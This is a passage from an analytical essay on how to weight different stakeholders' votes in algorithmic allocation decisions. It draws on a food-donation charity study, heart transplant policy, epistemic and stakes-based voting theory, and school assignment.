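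One of the rules they propose, Sequential Phragmén, achieves this by keeping a running total for each voter. Each decision adds one unit, shared among the voters who approve of the winner. The rule picks the option whose supporters would have the lowest total afterwards. Suppose 70 voters always want the pantry and 30 always want the shelter. The pantry wins the first two rounds. A third win would bring its supporters' totals to 3/70 each, while a first win for the shelter would bring its supporters' totals to only 1/30 each, so the shelter wins the third round. After ten rounds, the pantry has won seven times and the shelter three.

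This gives the minority its share of actual carloads, which the angular mean doesn't. But whether the shelter wins today depends on who won last week, so a dispatcher couldn't explain a decision from the organisations' features alone.

Chandak and colleagues tested their rules on data from the Moral Machine. Each respondent had answered only 13 comparisons, too few for an accurate individual model, so they too fitted one model per country, for 197 countries with more than 100 answers each. The models mostly agreed about random options, so the researchers used the 500 options, out of 240,000, on which the countries' rankings differed most. In each of 100 rounds, every country's model approved the option it ranked highest among 100 of these.

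They also trained one combined model on 100 answers from each country. In 84% of rounds, this model chose the same option as approval voting, which in this set-up means the option that the most countries put first. Equal representation in the training data therefore did not make the model blend the countries' views roughly in proportion. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly among countries and raised it for those near the bottom.

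Chandak and colleagues interpret this as a bias in the combined model towards majority and plurality opinions. They didn't test the cause separately, but a simple example shows how it could arise. Suppose six countries out of ten would spare the larger group in an accident, and four would spare the younger one. A model trained on equal samples from each country learns to give sparing the larger group a probability of about 60%. If the car always follows the more likely answer, it spares the larger group in every accident of this kind, even though the countries were sampled equally.

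The country models again hide minorities within each country, but the researchers' tests on real election ballots avoid this. The anonymised ballots came from 15 counties in California and Colorado, and each recorded one person's votes on many offices and proposals. In Shasta County, California, the 41 voting districts averaged 32 issues and 1,682 voters each. Choosing the most popular option on every issue repeatedly left some voters on the losing side. A proportional rule that considers all the issues together made satisfaction more equal with almost no loss in the average.

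That rule, Proportional Approval Voting, needs every vote before it makes any decision, so a charity that receives donations one at a time couldn't use it. Sequential Phragmén can make each decision without the later votes. Voters might still manipulate it, because no proportional rule for such decisions can fully prevent them from gaining by misreporting what they want, as Chandak and colleagues note.

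### Hearts and kidneys

Organ allocation has been a test case for this kind of work for some years. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and a program chooses among the possible swaps. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman and others, 2020) was an early attempt to build public values into such a program. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) describes a line of research in which researchers ask people which of two patients should come first.

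Zilberstein and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask people which of two patients should get a heart, because the question mixes up means and ends. Someone who picks the sicker patient may want to reduce deaths on the waiting list. But always putting the sicker patient first could give many hearts to people who will live only briefly afterwards, and the respondent can't see that from one pair of patients. The researchers therefore asked people to compare results for the whole US heart transplant system. In one example question, the second option meant 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 55 fewer transplants for socio-economically disadvantaged patients.

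Their program chose each new question to rule out as many remaining sets of weights as possible, and it needed about 40 questions per person to estimate weights for six outcomes. It then asked ten more questions to test the models, which predicted 76% of the answers correctly, or 80% excluding the cases that people found too close to call. For the 13 respondents who explained some of their choices in writing, the researchers also had language models predict the answers from the explanations. The best language model scored 79%, compared with 82% for the simple weighted sum.

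The researchers averaged everyone's weights equally and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting objective. In a simulator based on records from April to December 2019, they compared this policy with the current US policy and with a "greedy" policy that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years of life.

| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy policy | Trained policy |
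|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 10.1 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year of listing | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, patients from disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
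| Average distance a heart travels (miles) | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score, as a share of the best possible | | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The "best possible" score belongs to a policy that knows in advance which hearts and patients will arrive. Nearly all of the increase from 66% under the current policy to 95% comes from predicted years of life. The greedy policy considers only that outcome and still reaches 92%, so the other five weights add three points. The increase is therefore weaker evidence for asking people what they value than it first appears.

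Those three points matter a great deal to some patients. The trained policy raises the transplant rate in disadvantaged areas to 66.2%, from 60.8% under the greedy policy. A score that averages everyone's weights can barely change while one group's prospects change considerably. The size of the gain over the current policy is also uncertain. The simulator estimates how long each patient would have lived with or without a given heart, and the greedy and trained policies also rely on predicted years of life. Errors in those predictions may make both policies look better than they are.

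The 26 people whose weights the policy maximises came from academic communities. More than half had a doctorate, and 15 lived in the northeastern United States. Another 22 people quit the survey after about eight questions on average. The paper calls the respondents stakeholders but doesn't record whether any were patients, donors' relatives or surgeons, so nobody could use the data to test role weights. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that the number of responses is close to the number of large US transplant centres, but this doesn't make the respondents representative of those centres or their patients.

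Still, asking about outcomes may make it less risky to average people's weights. The researchers assumed that everybody wants more life years, more transplants and less travel, so no model can have a negative weight, and two people's weight vectors can never be more than 90 degrees apart. At that angle, a 30% minority wins about 26% of disputed pairs under averaging, as shown earlier, which is close to its share. People's models can be completely opposed when the questions are about individual patients, because some people count a criminal record against a patient and others may not. However, the researchers' assumption means that a model can't represent someone who rejects one of the assumed goals.

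The United States already ranks patients waiting for lung transplants by a weighted score. The weights came from an exercise in which participants said which of two attributes, such as blood type or distance, should count for more. Anyone could take part, which made the exercise more open than a survey of academics, but also made the result depend on who heard about it and had time.

### Compromise functions

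Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, separate outcomes from preferences differently. One model predicts what will happen after each possible action, and each stakeholder has a reward model that rates every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. Suppose a recipient organisation rates a delivery at 1 if the pantry accepts the food and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of acceptance is 90%, the organisation's expected reward from sending the food there is 0.9.

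A compromise function then turns everyone's expected rewards into a single choice. Suppose the rewards for sending food to the pantry are 0.4 for staff, 0.5 for drivers and 0.9 for recipients, and for the shelter they are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. Adding up the rewards favours the shelter, 1.9 to 1.8. Choosing the option with the higher minimum favours the pantry, where the least satisfied group gets 0.4, compared with 0.2 at the shelter. The two functions give different results even though both treat the three groups equally.

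The framework tests several functions on past cases and keeps the one that scores best on metrics the user chooses and weights. Vineis and colleagues report that in two case studies this produced better decisions on several metrics than prediction alone. That result is not very surprising, because a method selected for its score on those metrics has an advantage over one built only to predict outcomes.

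Designers using the framework can collect ratings from stakeholders or generate them artificially. If they generate them, the people affected may have contributed nothing to the models that represent them. Even with genuine ratings, whoever weights the metrics strongly influences which group prevails. In the example, the food goes to the shelter if average satisfaction counts most, but to the pantry if the least satisfied group does.

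## Arguments for and against giving roles unequal weight

The participants in the field study gave staff 46% of the vote and donors 11%. Whether they were right to do so depends on what entitles one person to more votes than another, which no experiment on recorded preferences can show. The main arguments for unequal weights are that some people know more and that some have more at stake. The main argument against them is that everyone has the same standing, however much they know or stand to lose.

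### Knowing more

Suppose a charity wants to know whether a pantry will manage to give out 60 cooked meals before they spoil. The question has a right answer, and everyone involved wants to find it. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush studied how to combine yes-or-no votes in such a case, and Shapley and Grofman also derived the solution in 1984. If people make their mistakes independently, each vote should have the weight

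w = log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the chance that the person is right.

To see why, suppose yes and no are equally likely before anyone votes. A yes from someone who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely when the true answer is yes as when it is no, so it multiplies the odds of yes by nine. If people vote independently, each vote multiplies the odds in this way, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum.

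| Chance of being right (p) | Effect on the odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | × 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 0.7 | × 2.33 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | × 9 | 2.20 |

Giving some people more weight than others can make a group's decisions more accurate. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) gives an example of five people voting yes or no, where three are right 60% of the time, one 70% and one 90%. Under the weights that make the group most accurate, the best member outweighs the other four combined, so the group is right 90% of the time. With equal votes it is right 82% of the time, which is worse than following its best member.

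By this standard, the field study's weights imply a large gap in ability. One staff model had about five times the weight of one recipient-organisation model. To justify that ratio, staff would have to be right 89% of the time if the recipient organisations' workers were right 60% of the time, and 98.7% of the time if those workers were right 70% of the time.

Staff may also be less independent than the rule assumes. Suppose three staff members are each right 90% of the time but always agree, because they share an office and get their news from the same phone calls. They should together get the weight of one person, 2.2. If six of eight recipients' workers, each right 70% of the time, disagree with the staff and the other two agree, the six have a four-vote lead worth 3.4 in total and should win. A program that treats the staff as independent gives them a weight of 6.6, so the staff win.

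The charity would also have to find out how often each person is right. Berend and Sapir, in *Range of asymptotic behaviour of the optimality probability*, call it very restrictive to assume that anyone fully knows this. But rough estimates may be enough. Abramowitz and Mattei consider a judge who rates people by how often they agree with him. If he is right only 60% of the time, he agrees with the best of the five on 58% of questions and gives that person a weight of 0.32 instead of 2.20. The best person then needs the support of at least one other, but the group is still right 89.8% of the time. Abramowitz and Mattei also cite simulations by Baharad and colleagues in which ideal weights did little better than equal ones. These results suggest that errors in the weights may do little harm, but they also weaken the case for unequal weights.

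A more serious problem is that the formula doesn't help when people disagree about what matters. Nitzan and Paroush assume that people have the same objectives and differ only in their ability to identify the right action. The charity can observe whether the pantry gives out the meals in time, so after a few months it could count how often each dispatcher had predicted correctly. But no such record could show who is right about how many minutes of driving a ten-point difference in poverty is worth. To give someone a p for that question, the charity would first have to decide on the correct answer, which would make the vote unnecessary.

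Those who favor giving staff a larger share can reply that many disagreements about values are partly about facts. A dispatcher who puts short trips first may believe that volunteers won't accept long ones, and dispatchers have seen more unclaimed trips than anyone. That is a good reason to use what staff know, but not necessarily to give them more votes. The charity could ask them how likely a driver is to accept each trip and include the answer as a feature in everyone's model. The logic of the formula also applies to such estimates, since Dietrich's *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures* proves a similar result for inputs other than votes, including degrees of belief. Recipients could then use the staff's knowledge while deciding for themselves how much a long drive matters. Letting staff keep their extra votes as well would count their knowledge twice.

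A role is a crude guide to knowledge, because a volunteer who has driven for ten years may know more than a dispatcher in their first week. Manfredi (2026), in *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, proposes using a short test to set each person's weight on each issue. Participants write multiple-choice questions and review one another's for relevance, accuracy and bias. They then answer a random selection of questions that they neither wrote nor reviewed. They lose points for wrong answers, to discourage guessing, but everyone gets at least a minimum score. A formula converts the score into a weight with an upper limit, unlike log(p/(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 1.

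The weights depend heavily on the choice of formula. Suppose the test has ten four-choice questions, and the driver gets eight right and the dispatcher five. Corrected for guessing, their scores are 7.3 and 3.3 out of 10. The driver counts 2.2 times as much as the dispatcher if weight is proportional to the score, and 4.8 times as much if it is proportional to the score squared. A third version imitates the log-odds rule and gives negative weight to anyone who scores below half. The dispatcher's vote would then count against whatever the dispatcher supported, even though five right answers is twice the average from guessing. Manfredi advises designers who want to avoid this to use one of the other two versions.

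Manfredi proves that weights that rise with ability improve the average quality of the combined vote whenever people differ in ability, because the votes that gain weight are right more often than those that lose it. But concentrating weight on fewer people also makes the result noisier, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the group is right more often. Manfredi finds that the group is right more often in numerical examples with particular spreads of ability, and leaves cheating and the validity of the tests to later work.

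In a food charity, the results would depend heavily on who wrote the questions. Staff might ask when the shelter's kitchen closes, while workers at recipient organisations might ask how families without a car get the food home. Every participant writes the same number of questions, so everyone would have an equal say in which knowledge is rewarded. With the field study's group sizes, recipient organisations would write 35% of the questions and staff 13%.

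### Having more at stake

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. If person i has stakes sᵢ, the person's share of the vote is

wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

They understand stakes broadly, and in their typical cases feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to earn extra power. Equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, which they think is a reasonable assumption about citizens in major elections. That assumption is less reasonable for a food charity, where every decision concerns the same thing and the same people always depend on the result.

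In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang give an example of how equal votes can select the option with less total value. A city asks its residents whether to allow taller buildings, which would provide more affordable housing. Out of every 100 residents, ten are renters at risk of losing their homes, and approval is worth 100 to each of them. The other 90 are homeowners, and rejection is worth 1 to each. The proposal loses 90 to 10, although approval is worth 1,000 in total and rejection only 90. If votes are proportional to stakes, it wins 1,000 to 90.

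Flanigan and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the best option's total benefit by the winner's. With equal votes, this ratio has no upper limit, since the renters' 100 could be any number. They prove that the ratio can't exceed m, the number of options, if votes are proportional to stakes and the option with the most weighted first choices wins.

To prove this, let each voter's weight be the benefit they would get from their favourite option. One of the m options must receive at least 1/m of the total weight, so the winner's supporters alone get at least 1/m of the sum of everyone's best possible benefits. No option can provide more than that sum.

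The result requires benefits to be non-negative and comparable between people. Voters must vote for whatever benefits them most, and whoever runs the vote must know each voter's stakes, measured by the benefit of their best option or by the gap between their best and worst. No rule without an element of chance can guarantee a ratio below m − 1, whatever single number it uses for each person's stakes. A rule that includes a lottery can reduce the limit to roughly the square root of m.

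For a choice between three organisations, the winner therefore provides at least a third of the greatest possible benefit. With the 380 organisations in the field study, the guarantee falls to 1/380, which is almost worthless. Under Borda, the rule the study used, stakes weights provide no guarantee. Suppose three people with equal stakes have three different favourites, but all put the same fourth organisation second. The fourth organisation wins with 6 points, because no favourite can get more than 5. If each person benefits only from their favourite, the winner benefits nobody. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case. If the second choice is nearly as good for everyone as the first, the winner is the best option.

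The argument also assumes that people vote for their own benefit, whereas Lee and colleagues treated each participant's model as an opinion about what does most good for society. If the homeowners had voted that way, they would have approved the taller buildings and the renters wouldn't have needed extra votes. People who all want the common good can still disagree about facts or values, but having more at stake doesn't make someone's answer better. Extra weight for recipients then makes more sense as a safeguard in case the others are less concerned with the common good than they think.

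Anyone who accepts the principle still has to decide what counts as a stake. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion for weighting votes is open to serious objections, and defend one based on personal autonomy instead. Such a criterion might give more weight to a family that depends on one pantry than to a volunteer who can decline any trip, even if both would lose an hour to a bad decision.

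### Measuring stakes

Giving more votes to people with more at stake gives them a reason to exaggerate their stakes. Flanigan and colleagues suggest holding several votes together and giving everyone the same budget of influence to spread across them, so that no one gains by claiming high stakes in every vote. The squares of a person's weights can add up to no more than 1. A volunteer whose stakes are 4 in a decision about driving distances and 3 in one about opening hours would do best with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. This follows only under strong assumptions, for example that voters regard every possible set of votes by others as equally likely.

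But a pantry manager with stakes of 40 and 30 would also choose 0.8 and 0.6. The budget shows which decision matters more to each person, but not who has more at stake overall. The organisers would have to choose decisions that together affect everyone about equally. Otherwise, the limit on the loss becomes m² times the ratio of the largest total stake to the smallest. With three options per decision and these two people, that is 9 × 10 = 90.

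Even honest people may have stakes that don't fit on one scale. A long trip takes an hour of a driver's time, while a missed delivery may leave a family without dinner. Farzulla (2026), in *The Axiom of Consent*, warns that stakes can be incomparable and uncertain, and that measuring them in money can miss dignity or irreversible harm. Farzulla recommends checking whether all plausible estimates lead to the same decision. Suppose a new delivery schedule needs the consent of people with at least half of the total stakes, and only the recipients agree to it. Staff, volunteers and donors have stakes of 20, 15 and 5. If the recipients' stakes are estimated at 60, they hold 60% of the total and the schedule passes. If their stakes are estimated at 30, they hold 43% and it fails. Here, Farzulla would report that the answer depends on an unresolved question of measurement.

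When people's stakes differ greatly, rough estimates can be enough. In the housing example, a renter's stakes are truly 100 times a homeowner's, but approval wins as long as the city estimates the ratio at more than nine. Flanigan and colleagues prove more generally that if the estimates inflate some people's stakes relative to others' by up to a factor δ, the limit on the loss grows by at most that factor. A charity might therefore be justified in giving recipients much more weight than donors without knowing exactly how much more. It would have less justification for choosing 24% for recipients and 19% for volunteers.

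Some claims shouldn't be weighed against others. If 500 drivers could each save ten minutes by delivering spoiled food, the total time saved would be large, but a shelter shouldn't have to outvote them to get safe food. Farzulla argues that a right that isn't open to trade-offs has to limit the options before anyone adds up votes. Otherwise, many small benefits could outweigh it.

### One person, one vote

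Equal votes avoid most of this measuring, but a better argument for them is that they treat each person's opinion as equally valuable. A charity that gives a dispatcher five times as many votes as a pantry worker treats the dispatcher's opinion as worth more before it has heard either of them. *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision Making* reports that political theorists widely consider equal weight for each person's opinion the defining feature of democracy, and quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl's view that all human beings are "of intrinsically equal worth". Maaser and Napel write that under one person, one vote, the result depends on how many votes an option gets and not on whose votes they are.

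Equal votes also give people a way to decide when they can't agree. Guerrero's *Power Inversion Democracy* describes people who want to act together but disagree about what to do. They could go their separate ways or wait until everyone agrees, which might never happen. Then someone suggests a vote in which everyone counts equally. People who can't agree about the decision are unlikely to agree about who is wise enough, or affected enough, to deserve extra votes, so equal votes are a natural choice.

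Equal weighting sets wᵢ = 1/n, so the result depends on who is included in n. The field study's 23 models represent people who replied to an email, and giving each model 4.3% of the vote is far from giving everyone affected an equal vote. For example, a carload of 60 meals might feed 60 people and involve one dispatcher, one driver and one donor. If all 63 could vote, the people eating the food would have 95% of the votes.

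Equal votes can be unfair when a decision affects some people much more than others. Flanigan and colleagues give the example of wheelchair ramps, which matter enormously to people who can't use stairs, though those people are a minority of voters. Treating people as equals might mean giving their interests equal weight, in which case someone with more at stake in a decision should have more say over it.

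Defenders of equal votes can answer that people in this position need rights rather than extra votes. A wheelchair user with ten votes could still lose to 100 neighbours, but someone with a legal right to a ramp doesn't have to win a vote. Using rights also means that nobody has to measure how much the ramp matters, and all voters keep the same status.

A charity could do something similar by guaranteeing each organisation a minimum. The field study recorded 1,760 donations and 380 organisations. Guaranteeing each organisation two donations would use 760 of them (43%) and leave 1,000 to allocate by equal vote. Some organisations couldn't take the food on offer at the right time, so the charity would need some flexibility.

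This reply seems right about serious harms, but it doesn't cover most of the decisions a food charity makes. No pantry has a right to a particular carload, and once two pantries have received their minimum, the next delivery may still matter far more to one than to the other. A higher minimum would protect the needier pantry better but leave less to vote on. Somebody also has to choose the minimum, and if the stakeholders vote on it, the same dispute about equal votes arises over that vote.

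Affected people can have more say in a discussion without getting more votes. Flanigan and colleagues mention an Australian deliberative poll on reconciliation between Indigenous and non-Indigenous people. In a deliberative poll, citizens discuss an issue in groups, and the organisers of this one deliberately over-represented Indigenous people in some groups. A charity could likewise invite more recipients than donors to discuss its rule and still count everyone's model equally, though this helps only if the other participants are willing to change their minds.

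### A formula for seven groups

Some designers try to combine these grounds in a single formula. Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a score for how seriously an AI-related incident threatens democracy. They combine the views of seven groups: democratic institutions, civil society organisations, regulators, technical experts, affected communities, industry and academic researchers. Each group k gets a total

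u_k = log L_k + β_k · expertise_k + γ_k · impact_k,

and its weight is exp(u_k) divided by the sum of exp(u) over all seven groups. L_k is a measure of how well the score's fitted settings match the group's views. The coefficient β_k ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and γ_k from 0.8 to 2.0, with the highest γ for affected communities.

Suppose technical experts score 1 for expertise and 0.2 for impact, while affected communities score 0.2 and 1. The experts get the highest β (1.5) and the lowest γ (0.8), the communities get the lowest β (0.5) and the highest γ (2), and both get the same L. The experts' total is 1.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.66, and the communities' is 0.5 × 0.2 + 2 × 1 = 2.10. The communities then have exp(0.44), or about 1.6 times, the experts' weight. If the communities' γ were 1.5 instead of 2, their total would be 1.60 and the experts would have slightly more weight. Both values of γ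 are within the published range, so whoever picks γ decides whether harm from the technology counts for more than expertise in it.

The units matter even more, as in Waggoner's benchmark formula. Sahoo and Chhawacharia don't specify a scale for expertise or impact. If the same scores were on a scale from 0 to 10, the totals would be 16.6 and 21, and the communities would have 81 times the experts' weight.

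Adding the terms also means that enough expertise can make up for not being affected at all. Anyone who thinks that only affected people, or only competent people, should have a say would reject this. Impact counts twice for affected communities, once in their score and again in their higher γ. Expertise here means technical expertise, although Sahoo and Chhawacharia say elsewhere in the paper that affected communities have evidence of harm that audits and simulations can't capture.

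If one group's views fit the score's settings a tenth as well as another's, the L_k term gives it a tenth of the other group's starting weight. When impact is scored from 0 to 1, the impact term can multiply a group's weight by at most exp(2), or about 7.4, which isn't enough to make up the difference. A community that sees the risks very differently from everyone else could therefore lose most of its influence because it disagrees.

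Even deciding which groups to list is a moral choice. If the seven groups had equal total weight, each would have a seventh, whether it represented a few companies or millions of people. Technical experts and academic researchers are listed separately, so together they would have two sevenths, but merging them into one group would reduce their share to one sixth.

Sahoo and Chhawacharia accept that such a score is inherently political and argue that a formula at least makes the trade-offs explicit and open to challenge. This is a fair defence, since it would be much harder to make the criticisms above of a committee's unrecorded judgement. But under their proposal, if groups still can't agree after deliberation, the most protective assessment from directly affected communities prevails. In the most divisive cases, stakes therefore override the formula, and the coefficients matter mainly when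 the groups are already fairly close. Sahoo and Chhawacharia plan to test the score on past cases such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

### Staff, recipients, volunteers and donors

The table sets out what the four groups in the field study know best and what they have at stake.

| Group | What they know best | What they have at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | The operation as a whole | Their workload and the charity's future |
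| Recipient organisations | What their clients need and what they can store | A great deal, mostly on their clients' behalf |
| Volunteers | Which trips they would accept | Their time on each trip |
| Donors | The food they give | Little once the food has gone |

Differences in knowledge most clearly justify giving staff more weight, as most participants thought. They also justify giving recipient organisations more weight on some questions, but those organisations' stakes may bias their answers. A pantry manager knows best whether the pantry can use 60 meals, but also has the most to gain from saying yes. The log-odds rule assumes that both the manager and the charity want the right answer. The charity could address this by recording how often each pantry accepted food and then had to throw it away.

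Volunteers hardly need a vote to contribute their knowledge, since the app already records which trips they accept. Their stakes are real but limited, because they can turn a trip down. Equality is almost the only argument for giving donors weight. If each participant had an equal vote, donors would have 26% of the total, but if weights depended on stakes, they would probably get less than the study's 11%. If everyone who eats the food also had an equal vote, the donors' share would be close to zero.

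These conflicts are easier to handle if the charity doesn't use one set of weights for everything. Staff and recipients could predict whether food will arrive and get eaten, with weights based on how accurate each person has been. Rights and guaranteed minimums could rule out some options. The charity would still have to decide how much need should count against distance, and it is hard to justify giving staff 46% of the weight in that decision. Their knowledge of drivers and pantries would already be in the predictions that everyone's model uses. They have less at stake than the people waiting for food, and one vote per model would give them 13%.

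Recipient organisations have a good claim to more than their 24% of the weight, but how much more depends on the argument. Equal votes among the participants would give them 35%, and weights based on their clients' stakes could give them well over half. Staff could still object that they, unlike the recipients, are accountable for what happens to the food.

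## Who sets the weights, and who answers for the decision

A charity that lets its stakeholders vote on the role weights must first decide how much each stakeholder's vote counts. If it puts that question to a vote, it needs another set of weights, and the same problem recurs with each further vote. In the food-donation study, Lee and colleagues stopped after one step by counting all the participants' proposals equally. The averaged role weights gave staff 46% of the vote and donors 11%.

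Counting people equally when they choose the weights and unequally afterwards resembles an election, in which citizens with one vote each choose a government whose members have far more power than they do. The difference is that citizens can vote again a few years later. Lee and colleagues planned to let people comment online on the features, the stakeholder groups and the measures of success, but they didn't mention the weights.

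Counting proposals equally also favours whichever group makes more of them. If the 15 people behind the figures were the 15 who finished every session, they included three staff, five people from recipient organisations, five volunteers and two donors. Staff would then account for 20% of the proposals, compared with 13% of the models, because none of them dropped out.

The study doesn't publish the individual proposals, so suppose the three staff members each asked for 60% for staff and the other twelve suggested 42.5%, which also averages 46%. If the charity used the new weights to vote on the weights again, the staff's proposal would count for 46% and staff would get 50.6%. Further rounds would settle at 51.5%, enough for staff to win any bloc vote alone. Another vote would then return the same weights, but this doesn't justify them. If every group asked for all the votes, a vote under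 any set of weights would return those same weights, including 100% for donors.

Requiring unanimous consent would end the regress, because anyone could block a decision, however small their weight. Farzulla starts from the principle that nobody should be bound by a commitment they didn't authorise, and treats majority thresholds as relaxations of it. But the existing arrangement continues until everyone agrees, so dispatchers who already choose the recipients would lose nothing by refusing.

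The charity's board could set the weights, since it has the legal authority and people know where to complain. But the board may still get them wrong. Lee and colleagues mention software for scheduling Boston's school start times. Its designers wanted to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the community. After a public backlash, the city never adopted the software.

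A random panel would take the choice away from people with established interests, but it could leave out smaller groups. In the earlier carload example, 60 of the 63 people affected were eating the food. A panel of 12 drawn from a large population with those proportions has a 56% chance of including only people eating the food. The organisers could reserve seats for staff and drivers, but reserved seats are a kind of role weight, and the organisers would have to decide how many to reserve.

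### Weighting one another

The philosopher Keith Lehrer and the mathematician Carl Wagner developed another way out, in which the members of a group weight one another. Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan (2012), in *Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect*, trace its mathematics to earlier work by French in 1956 and DeGroot in 1974. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among all the members, including themselves, according to how much they respect each one's judgement. They then replace their own proposal with the weighted average

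new xᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives person j and xⱼ is j's current proposal. Everyone repeats this with the same weights until the proposals agree.

The weights in the table come from lecture slides, *Is Rational Disagreement Possible?* (2014). The roles and the proposals for the staff's share of the vote are invented.

| Person | Weight on dispatcher | Weight on recipients' worker | Weight on driver | First proposal | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
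|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 60% | 47% | 45% | 44.7% |
| Recipients' worker | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 30% | 40% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Driver | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 40% | 47.5% | 45.4% | 44.8% |

The proposals settle at 44.6%. The first proposals of the dispatcher, the worker and the driver count for 0.41, 0.36 and 0.23 of this result. These are the only shares that another round leaves unchanged. For the dispatcher, for example, 0.41 × 0.50 + 0.36 × 0.25 + 0.23 × 0.50 = 0.41. (The slides print 0.5, 0.275 and 0.225, which fail this test.)

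The method requires that no weight be negative and that everyone keep the same weights from round to round. Lehrer also requires each member to respect every other, directly or through a chain. The driver may ignore the recipients' worker, for example, if the driver trusts the dispatcher and the dispatcher trusts the worker. If staff and donors trusted only each other, and recipients and drivers did the same, the charity would end up with two figures. When everyone is connected, the process settles on one figure as long as at least one person keeps some weight for themselves. Otherwise it may never settle, since two people who each gave all their weight to the other would swap 60% and 30% forever.

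Lehrer argues that refusing to average is dogmatic because it amounts to giving everyone else a weight of zero. Martini and colleagues disagree, arguing that someone can take the others' opinions into account once and then reasonably stop, because later rounds show only that the others have changed their opinions and add no new evidence about the question. They also see no compelling reason to use this kind of average for factual questions. A weighted geometric mean would also converge, at 42.6% in the example.

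They think the method suits disagreements about values better. In those disagreements, the weights can express how much each person cares about the others' wishes, and a group that wants to agree has a reason to keep averaging. Choosing role weights involves both facts and values, so this defence applies to only part of the choice.

More seriously, people choose how much weight to keep for themselves. If the dispatcher kept 0.9 and divided the rest as before, the dispatcher's proposal would count for 78% of the result and the staff's share would settle at 54%. Martini and colleagues discuss the objection that this is a covert dictatorship. They reply that, on matters of value, stubbornness can be a sign of a strong preference. For example, a friend who insists on a Thai restaurant may be a vegetarian. But they recognise that stubborn people may just not care what others want, and a weight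 of 0.9 looks the same in both cases.

Even generous people may favour those they know. The slides show that if everyone gives equal weight to themselves and each of their contacts, a person's final influence is proportional to their number of contacts, counting themselves. Suppose staff and drivers both deal with donors, recipient organisations and each other, while clients know only the recipient organisations. Staff, drivers and recipient organisations then have four contacts each, donors have three and clients have two. Clients get 2/17 of the influence, or 12%, the least of any group, because only the recipient organisations know them.

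### Choices that come before the weights

Whoever runs the process decides whom to invite and which roles to recognise before anyone discusses weights. Farzulla points out that a designer who wrongly gives some people a stake of zero removes them from the group whose consent counts.

The list of features works the same way. Lee and colleagues took theirs from earlier interviews with stakeholders, keeping the features that people mentioned most often and that had reliable data. Some interviewees thought it mattered how quickly an organisation could pass food on to its clients. The final eight features don't include this, so it had zero weight in every learned model, however much a participant cared about it.

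The options may also leave out what people want most. Robertson and Salehi (2020) make this argument about San Francisco's public schools in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*. From 2011, families ranked as many of the city's 72 elementary schools as they liked, and a program tried to satisfy their rankings within the places available. The district hoped for more diverse schools and fairer access to good ones. By 2018, its board had seen enough evidence of failure to vote for a complete redesign of the system.

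Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and found that compiling a list of schools took more time than some families had. Parents relied on friends for advice, and well-off white parents said their circle strongly preferred a few schools. Those schools often already had more white, well-off pupils. Even if every child had got their first choice, the schools would have remained heavily segregated by race and income.

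Families also couldn't use a ranking to ask for a better school nearby, because they could rank only the schools that existed. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council wanted strong programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources, and protected places in those programmes for local children. A family with no car and no school bus on the route couldn't use a place at a better school across the city.

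Giving such families priority didn't solve this. The district favoured applicants from the neighbourhoods with the lowest-performing schools, and most of those eligible got into their first choice, but many of them still enrolled in under-served schools. Extra weight is of limited use to people whose available options are all poor.

Robertson and Salehi accept that collecting preferences can be useful where people have fairly equal power and resources, and cite the food-donation study as an example of how this can build trust. Their argument also applies less directly to that study because parents ranked schools for their own child, whereas the charity's participants judged where food would do most good. They recommend something similar for schools, such as asking families to weight features like distance or language programmes, or to help decide which groups get priority. They would let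 the community discuss which features to include.

This would help with selfish or poorly informed rankings, but not with missing options. A pantry worker whose clients most need a Saturday delivery can't say so by weighting poverty against travel time. But a dispatcher with 60 meals to place by six o'clock can't reopen the question of Saturday deliveries. Every decision needs a limited list of options, and the charity could discuss the larger questions at another time. It would be a mistake, though, to treat a vote on carloads as evidence that people are satisfied with the whole service.

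### Speaking for the clients

Lee and colleagues didn't invite clients partly because clients lacked the hands-on experience to judge how a decision would affect the other groups. This reason seems weak. Clients don't need to know how dispatching works to have an opinion on whether food should go to a very poor neighbourhood 45 minutes away or a less poor one nearby, and the charity could explain the consequences to them.

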